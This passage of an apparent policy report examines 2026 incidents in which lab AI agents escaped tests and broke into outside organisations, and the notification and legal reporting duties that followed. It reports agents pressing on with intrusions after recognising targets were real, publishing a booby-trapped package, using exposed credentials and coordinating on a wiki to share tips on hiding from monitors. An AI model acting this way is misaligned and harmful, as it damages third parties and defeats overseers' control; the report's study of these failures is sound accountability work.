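The refusals may have affected the search for the sender as well as the clean-up. The same analysis extracted the technical traces that could identify an attacker, which would have included OpenAI's hostname. Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost before switching models, so it is unclear whether the refusals delayed the match with OpenAI.

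It has not named the providers either, and OpenAI may have been one of them. Still, the contrast is uncomfortable for the labs, because OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the agents in its test to measure everything the models could do, while similar filters kept the victim from studying the resulting attack.

The filters have a good justification. Anyone can claim to be a defender, as the GTG-1002 attackers did, and a filter that accepted such claims would be easy to get round. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It sent its comments to the providers and advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

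That advice is harder for a small organisation to follow. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for people without Hugging Face's equipment. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines at a cost that was not outrageous. A public library, for example, would still need someone who knew how to set it up, preferably before an attack.

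Labs can instead give approved defenders access to less restricted models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected to being directed to a closed programme that vets applicants. Republic World's *AI vs AI* quotes him as saying defenders need powerful tools "within hours or even minutes". His complaint is fair if an organisation has to apply during an attack. A lab could avoid the delay by approving organisations in advance, but this would favour those that expect to be attacked and have staff to apply. OpenAI's technical report urges wider use of AI for defence, but does not discuss the refusals or offer victims a quick way past the filters.

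Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that dozens of other companies, led by Nvidia, responded on 27 July by announcing the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them had a commercial interest in open-source AI and had just signed a letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo also reports the opposing concern that people can sometimes strip the safety measures from such models.

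After meeting OpenAI's executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly called on the company to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, explains that Delangue wanted complete step-by-step records of what the models had done, rather than a company's summary. Some security researchers thought he was making too much of a badly isolated test environment.

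OpenAI had already promised a review and a technical report, in a statement on 24 July quoted by Fortune (2026). By the end of the month, it had not publicly agreed to either of Delangue's requests. Its August report gives times for dozens of the agents' actions, but it is a summary written by the company that ran the agents.

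## Labs notifying the organisations their models reached, from July 2026

From late July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also contacted organisations that, unlike Hugging Face, had not noticed a break-in, to tell them that one of the lab's internal agents had entered their systems weeks or months earlier. This is called a third-party notification. The agent has usually stopped by the time the message arrives, so the recipient has nothing to shut down, but it still needs to find out what the agent took or changed and fix the weakness that let it in.

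### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found transcripts that day suggesting that Claude might have reached it, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests. By 24 July, it had identified six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

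All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. This happened because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that supplied the environment.

The three incidents were quite different:

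- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company.
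- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped by itself when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic sent its notices on Monday 27 July and published its findings three days later. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected the break-in, and was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic's page still said this in early September, but it may have been out of date, or Anthropic may not have got through.

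The three notices did not cover everyone whose systems Claude had reached. Fifteen systems ran the PyPI package, but Anthropic mentions contacting only the security company and the PyPI team, to whom it gave technical traces of the attack. The owners of the other 14 systems may be hard to identify, since a download record might contain little more than a network address. Writing to the owners of all 9,000 scanned targets would make less sense, because machines on the internet receive automated scans constantly.

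The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the most important question after an incident like this is who knew, and when. The firm is troubled that in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases the affected companies "did not identify the activity themselves". This is true of the two companies Anthropic reached, but in OpenAI's case Hugging Face found the intruder itself and lacked only the sender's name. The firm also points out, more convincingly, that in both cases the lab held the main record of what had happened but examined it only after an unrelated event. Anthropic had transcripts dating back to April but did not know what was in them until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

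The firm suggests that companies ask their model providers and testing vendors for a contractual right to be told about such incidents. That would help a lab's customers, but not a company that Claude found only because its domain name resembled a fictional one, and which may never have had a contract with Anthropic or Irregular.

### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI's review is much larger than Anthropic's. It goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The Indian newspaper Mint reports that it covers activity on external systems that nobody had explicitly requested. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of data to examine and expects the work to take months. It is using its own models to read much of the data on about 7,000 dedicated processors, which costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information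 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Anthropic finished its first search in two days because it looked only at cyber tests in which Claude might have been online. OpenAI is also searching ordinary training runs, in which models practise research tasks. This makes its review slower and more expensive, but more likely to find agents that broke into a system during a routine task such as looking up a statistic.

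The review's early results concerned accounts rather than whole systems. HRD's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident* quotes a late-July update in which OpenAI said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had used four accounts on four outside services. The agents had found the login details exposed in public. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store files, and only read what was in the other two. A lab in this position may have to notify both the account's owner, who needs to change the password, and the service, which can look up the owner if the lab knows only a username.

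On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties and would continue as it found more cases. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, lists the sorts of activity that lead to a notice:

- a model may have bypassed a security control, for example by using an exposed access key or by sending a website text that its server treats as a command;
- a model may have made an online service slower or unavailable;
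- a model's "misaligned" behaviour, meaning actions that nobody intended or approved, harmed a website in some other way.

The last of these includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam". Its models posted messages on other people's sites, sometimes using public wiki pages to leave messages for one another, and the site owners had to clean up.

Early in October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* and many other outlets reported the figure as that week's news, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) specifies that it covers notices sent by 26 September, only one day after the statement that mentioned dozens. OpenAI may have sent a large batch at once, but "dozens" was more likely a loose or slightly old count. Either way, the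 increase does not show that agents were suddenly reaching more sites. The review still had months to run, so the total by December was presumably higher, but "more than 100" remains the last firm public figure.

Many of the recipients are governments, universities and public agencies. OpenAI explains that research tasks often send models to authoritative sources of public information. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected.

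OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies when it thinks this is necessary to protect them, and leaves each one free to announce the incident itself. This is reasonable at first, because naming a website before its owner has repaired it would show criminals where to look, but the reason weakens once the flaw is fixed. Without names, outsiders cannot check a reported total of organisations, and people whose data an organisation holds depend on that organisation to tell them about the incident.

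On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found nearly 30 edits the agents made between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. One researcher also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so had written one person's access key into a log that anyone could read. The key's owner does not own a website, but needs a warning as much as the university does.

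### What counts as a break-in

A lab often cannot decide alone whether a notice is necessary, because it does not know what each website's owner meant to allow. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of incidents involving four Australian public bodies, which include one clear break-in and three cases that are harder to classify.

An OpenAI model broke into a server at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

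At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and the settings of a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department intended to make accessible. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool sends credentials for requesting data to every visitor's browser. A model used the tool to obtain configuration details and operational logs as well as crime figures. OpenAI could only guess whether the logs were meant to be public, but the bureau's staff would know.

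The fourth body was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and tried but failed to get past the institute's access controls. Nothing was compromised, but the institute can still use this information to check that the controls held in every attempt and to look for other visitors who tried the same thing.

These cases favour a low threshold for sending notices, because a stolen key could stay in use for months if the lab doesn't report it, whereas checking an unnecessary notice takes the recipient some hours. But recipients may stop reading the notices if a lab sends hundreds of trivial ones, so each should state near the top how serious the lab thinks the incident is.

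### The Medicare portal

The best-documented notice concerns the break-in at Services Australia, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events, with times given in Australian Eastern time.

OpenAI had set an experimental internal agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics. It found that the server would run instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring a password. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's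 medical records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

The text of the notice supports him. After at least 29 days of preparation, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as summarised by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the notice would have had less reason to replace its passwords and keys. OpenAI may have found the credentials only later, or the two documents may use the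 word differently. But the month's delay did not produce a complete account, and an early warning followed by corrections would have served the agency better.

OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning and referred to a "security vulnerability", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message until 2:12 in the afternoon of Friday 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived.

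Services Australia then handled the email much like a report of a software flaw. On Monday its security team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday 15 September it confirmed that it was, with help from the penetration testers who test the agency's own defences. Some checking was sensible, because anybody can write an email claiming to come from OpenAI. But the intrusion had already happened, and a clearer subject line, such as "our model entered your server on 18 June", might have prompted a faster response.

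The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence service, on the same Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator found out four days later. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's staff and provide evidence. Bot Mutiny adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in the month. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

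Both sides therefore lost time, though OpenAI lost far more. The government's messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A lab and a recipient could avoid this problem by agreeing on a publication date in their first conversation, but OpenAI and the government did not have theirs until almost two weeks after the email.

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September. At the October hearing Kwon apologised and promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that OpenAI had by then given notice of six Australian government sites, two more than in its September statement. At the same hearing Anthropic said a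 review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems.

The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. It was also considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By November, it was considering criminal liability for AI companies that fail to prevent certain violations, with legislation planned for 2027, according to a Vietnamese news report, Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*.

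Despite its faults, the notice led Services Australia to a security flaw in its server that the agency had not known about and that a criminal could also have found. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the notice.

### When an outside firm runs the test

Services Australia had only one company to deal with, but Anthropic's three incidents also involved Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In an arrangement like this, either company can stop an agent. The lab can stop serving the model, and the testing firm can disconnect or shut down its machines.

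Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July and notified both Irregular and the victims on 27 July, so it was evidently able to stop the tests without Irregular's help. The delay in notifying a testing firm matters if the firm works for several labs. Had Irregular known sooner, it could have checked whether the same mistake had put other clients' models online and warned those clients earlier.

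Meta, another Irregular client, disclosed in August that its own model had broken into an outside organisation. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration and compared the case to those at other labs. Meta has not named the organisation, and it is unclear whether Meta's test took place before or after Anthropic found its own incidents.

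Anthropic, rather than the testing firm Irregular, told the victims. This was probably the better choice because Anthropic had the transcripts, which record each command and the model's stated reason for it, so it could answer questions about what Claude had taken. Anthropic also said that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular commented more generally that such risks "will require closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

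A victim who noticed the attack first would have had a harder time getting it stopped. The connections came from the test environment, so a network address would probably have led to Irregular or to the company hosting its machines, and neither name suggests Claude. If the victim had reached Irregular, the firm could have shut down the machine at once. But by Anthropic's account, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online, so Irregular's staff might well have told the victim that the attack could not be coming from their test.

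Labs and testing firms could settle this in their contracts. Each should be able to stop a test without the other's permission, and one of them should be responsible for notifying outsiders. If a contract assigns either duty to "the parties" jointly, each may wait for the other to act.

### How long the victims waited

The table compares three cases with known dates. "Lab knew" means the lab had identified a connection between its own agent and the organisation.

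| Case | Agent acted | Lab knew | Organisation told | Action to notice | Had the organisation noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes |
| Services Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 84 days | No |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | 24 July | 27 July | 88 to 117 days | No, in at least two of Anthropic's three cases |

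The last row shows a range because Anthropic gives only the month. Most press reports give the gap for Services Australia as 84 days, counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, it was just under 83 days.

Hugging Face heard soonest. It was the only one of the three organisations that had found the intrusion itself, so it had its own records to compare with OpenAI's. The others had no evidence until a lab wrote to them.

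Most of the delay came before the lab knew about the incident. Anthropic sent its notices three days after it identified the incidents, over a weekend. If OpenAI had been as quick, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 58 days after the break-in. Labs would therefore shorten the delay more by reading their agents' records while a test is running than by sending notices faster. If OpenAI's new monitoring meets its target of alerting staff within 30 minutes, a delay like the first 55 days of the Medicare case could shrink to hours.

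A long delay in notification does the most harm when the agent has taken something that still works. Claude extracted one company's credentials, which remained in a transcript that Anthropic's staff had not read. Anthropic has not reported any later misuse, but the company could not replace credentials it did not know had been copied, and another intruder could have found them by the same basic methods.

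### What a call to the lab could have changed

A staffed emergency line at each lab would not have shortened any of the delays in the table for an organisation that had noticed nothing. Services Australia could not have called OpenAI in June, because it did not learn of the break-in until September. Even a night-shift analyst who spotted the agent would have had little chance of stopping it, because the agent seems to have got in within about an hour and the analyst would have needed that hour to work out which lab to call.

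Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. He is right that better detection has to come first, though the advice may sound graceless from the company whose agent broke in. Lowenstein Sandler suggests organisations ask whether their logs would distinguish an autonomous system from routine automated traffic, and who reviews those logs. An emergency number is of little use to an organisation until it can answer these questions.

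The PyPI case is a partial exception, because the registry's security systems detected Claude's package and removed it after about an hour. However, the package looked like ordinary malware, and nothing about it is known to have pointed to Anthropic. PyPI's staff had no particular reason to suspect an AI lab, let alone a specific one.

A contact line would have been more useful to the volunteers who run DseWiki, a German wiki that anyone can edit. On 7 September Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, sharing tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The moderators noticed and began deleting the pages in June. One agent responded by directing the others to a backup page. About half the agents' accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

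Anybody can choose a username, so those names did not prove that the agents were OpenAI's, but they did give the moderators a company to ask, which Hugging Face did not have. The moderators could also have given OpenAI exact times and thousands of distinctive sentences to search for. Researchers who studied the wiki reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that the company could stop these agents once it knew about them. If the moderators had called in June, OpenAI might have stopped the agents sooner. It might also have learned, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents were coordinating on public websites.

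People other than the victim could use such a line too. The researchers who found agents on the chemistry wiki had already attributed the activity, while a teacher who runs a small site may never check its edit history. A lab that accepts reports only from a site's owner would turn away the people most likely to have noticed the problem.

A published number would also help after a notice arrives. The recipient could call it to check that the notice is genuine, instead of trusting the contact details in an email that a criminal might have sent, and could ask which credentials to replace first. Services Australia took 12 days to accept OpenAI's offer of a briefing, so a number alone would not guarantee a quick conversation, but it would remove one reason to hesitate.

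A lab that discovers a break-in at another organisation has to find someone there who can act on it, just as a victim does when it tries to reach a lab. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email waited a day and a half in an inbox that Services Australia staff opened once a day. The phone number of the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre would have saved the most time, because the centre works around the clock and its analysts investigated the breach overnight once they had the report. Anthropic had even more trouble with its third organisation, which it had not reached when it published.

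## What the law requires labs to report, and to whom

The main AI laws, which are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois, require labs to report the worst incidents to a public authority. None of them requires a lab to tell an organisation that one of the lab's agents has broken into the organisation's systems. The state laws' thresholds are so high that labs would probably not have had to report either the Hugging Face intrusion or the break-in at Services Australia. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU duty covers agents that escape from internal tests. An affected organisation cannot use any of the four laws to demand that a lab stop an agent.

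### The reporting duties

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models on the European market. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

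- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, but the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice does. The Commission accepts the code as a way for labs to show that they comply with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code, a lab has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*), five days for a cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Each period starts when the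 lab learns of its model's involvement.

OpenAI has signed the whole code. The Act's own list of harms does not include break-ins. Without the five-day category, a lab could more easily argue that an agent that copied some files and damaged nothing had not caused a serious incident.

The three US state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide into four categories. Three require actual harm. The first two are tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and losing control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have used deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.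 The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
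| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In California and Illinois, that urgent report goes to law enforcement or another suitable public safety authority.

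None of the four laws requires the lab to tell the affected organisation. A copy of the state report would not help the organisation much. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. A security team would need network addresses, exact times and a list of stolen credentials. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, so the organisation could not get one by asking the state.

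### Reports from outsiders

California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from members of the public. CalMatters (2025) describes this as a channel for reporting catastrophic risks. An online platform under attack could use it, but would have to explain why the attack counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not require the office to contact the lab or to reply within a set time.

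SB 53 also requires a lab releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer" (Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*). This comes closer to a contact line, but an ordinary web form would probably be enough, because the rule does not require anyone to read the messages at night.

In Europe, the AI Office opened an online complaints tool in August 2026, but it doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a lab's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. A shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model could therefore complain that OpenAI had failed to report an incident, but a public library that an OpenAI agent had broken into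 could not, unless it had also built something on OpenAI's models. Insiders, such as a lab's engineers and contractors, have an anonymous channel.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the attack on Hugging Face (Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, so its report was well within the code's five-day limit. The Commission could not yet have fined it for reporting late.

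It is less clear that OpenAI had to report. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the main model was unreleased. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that the other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also consider the attack reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. A Commission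 official takes the broader view that the Act can apply whenever a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

The argument that relies on GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the safest basis for a duty to report, because it holds however a court reads the exemption. But it makes the duty depend on which models a lab happened to test together. If OpenAI had tested only its research model, the same attack might not have been reportable. The argument also would not cover the one Anthropic break-in that involved an unreleased Claude model.

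The answer is clearer in the United States, where California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but the models may equally have used every means available without hiding anything. The incident could count as outside a test designed to provoke deception, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill and OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the two lawyers conclude that the incident "arguably" did not meet it.

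That result surprised people partly because of how journalists had described the law. When California passed SB 53, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs) listed autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents that labs would have to report. The law's definition covers such an attack only if it causes catastrophic harm or meets one of the other tests. New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January, so if the Hugging Face attack were repeated in 2027, labs probably would not have to report it there either.

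### The Medicare portal

The break-in at Services Australia is even less likely to qualify under the state laws. Although OpenAI's agent entered the server during ordinary research rather than a test set up to provoke the behaviour, nobody was hurt, there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, and retrieving files from a statistics server is weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

The agent was experimental and internal, and the harm occurred in Australia, so OpenAI could argue that the research exemption in EU law covers the agent and that the break-in had no effect on the European market. But a model that runs commands on a government server without permission has plainly caused a cybersecurity breach, and under the code, labs are to report such breaches within five days. No court has considered the question. Australian law imposed no specific duty to report AI incidents at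 the time.

The table shows when reports would have been due if each law had applied. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so the dates in the Medicare column are the latest possible.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU code: 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
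| California: 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |

Even under California's deadline, a state authority would have received a report two weeks before Services Australia heard anything, but it would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries' authorities if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. They also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies.

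### Incidents without obvious damage

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that it interprets the EU reporting duty narrowly. According to independent researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May 2026 and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

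Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the incident at DseWiki, the German wiki that agents used as a message board. The Next Web and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) say the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it from OpenAI. Euractiv, writing eleven days after ABC Color, says OpenAI did not report it. In the remarks ABC Color quotes, the Commission's spokesman confirmed "an incident report" without naming the incident, so he may have meant the one about Hugging Face. He also declined to give the report's date, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI delayed unduly.

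The Next Web notes that misbehaviour without measurable harm has no clear reporting deadline. The volunteers who had to delete thousands of pages might say they were harmed, but a few weeks of cleanup is hard to describe as serious damage to property. Harm that builds up from many small actions is also hard to fit into the rules. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* makes this criticism of the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. It argues that the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not clearly have been reportable under the draft, because the attackers had split it into innocent-looking tasks.

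### Data-protection and cyber-incident law

Older laws require notice after a break-in, usually from the victim. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation must normally notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to the people concerned is high, it must tell them too. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires organisations in important sectors to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

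An organisation that hasn't noticed an incident has no reporting deadline until a lab notifies it. It may then have three days to find out what an agent did months earlier, and will depend on the lab for most of the facts. If OpenAI's notice to Services Australia had gone to a European hospital whose patient records an agent had copied, the incorrect information about credentials could have led the hospital to mislead its regulator.

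Neither law requires the company behind an intruding agent to warn the agent's target. It is unsettled whether a lab becomes responsible under the GDPR for personal data that its agent has copied onto the lab's own servers. If it does, the lab might have to delete the data and answer to a regulator, but the GDPR would still not give the target a way to shut down the agent.

### Who can order a stop

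The Commission has the strongest powers of any authority under the four laws. It can demand documents and information from a lab, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. It can then request that the lab reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A lab that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

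These powers are better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than to stopping a running agent. An evaluation would take far longer than the two and a half days that OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face. Withdrawing a model would cut off every customer in Europe because of what one agent did. It would also have no effect on an internal model that was never on the market.

For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, national authorities must act within seven days of a notification. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that the Commission's draft guidance makes an organisation using a high-risk system responsible for the provider's reporting duties if the provider does not answer it within 24 hours. But this rule helps the system's user rather than an organisation that the system is attacking, and most coding and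 research agents are not high-risk under the Act.

On 29 August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act, including a set about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October it wanted more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). At that point it had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, so a fine would probably lead to a court case over the testing exemption.

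California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but the law does not let the state switch off a model. Illinois can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law, so an affected organisation cannot sue under it (Carahsoft).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used more general laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Both laws let courts order a company to change its conduct, so Bonta could in principle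 win an order on how OpenAI monitors and stops its tests. But he filed four months after the attack and will need much longer to get a judgment.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company did not tell the authorities about violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who carried out a mass school shooting (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The case concerns a human user rather than an agent, but if the province wins, labs may have to warn people in situations that the AI laws do not cover. The US Federal Trade Commission and the Senate have also opened inquiries. They can make labs explain whom they told and when, but only after the event, which is too late to help a platform with an agent in its systems.

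National security is the exception to this slow pace, because a government can force a lab to act quickly. A June 2026 US government order on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. But that order concerned who could use the models, and a shop or a library could not have asked for it.

### The duty on companies that host content

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store other people's content to let anybody report illegal material electronically. The notice should explain why the material is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. The company has to acknowledge the notice, decide on it carefully and without unreasonable delay, and tell the sender its decision. It does not have to remove everything people report, but a well-founded notice can establish that it knew about illegal material, and if it then fails to act quickly,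 it can lose its protection from liability.

If an agent publishes a libellous blog post about somebody in Europe, that person can send a notice to the site that hosts the blog. A company that rents out servers is also a host, so a platform could report stolen files that an agent has stored there. But when a lab's model generates the next password for a harness to try, the lab is not storing content for a customer in the ordinary sense, so the hosts' duty to handle such notices almost certainly does not apply to it. The platform could therefore get the stolen files taken down without stopping the agent that stole them.

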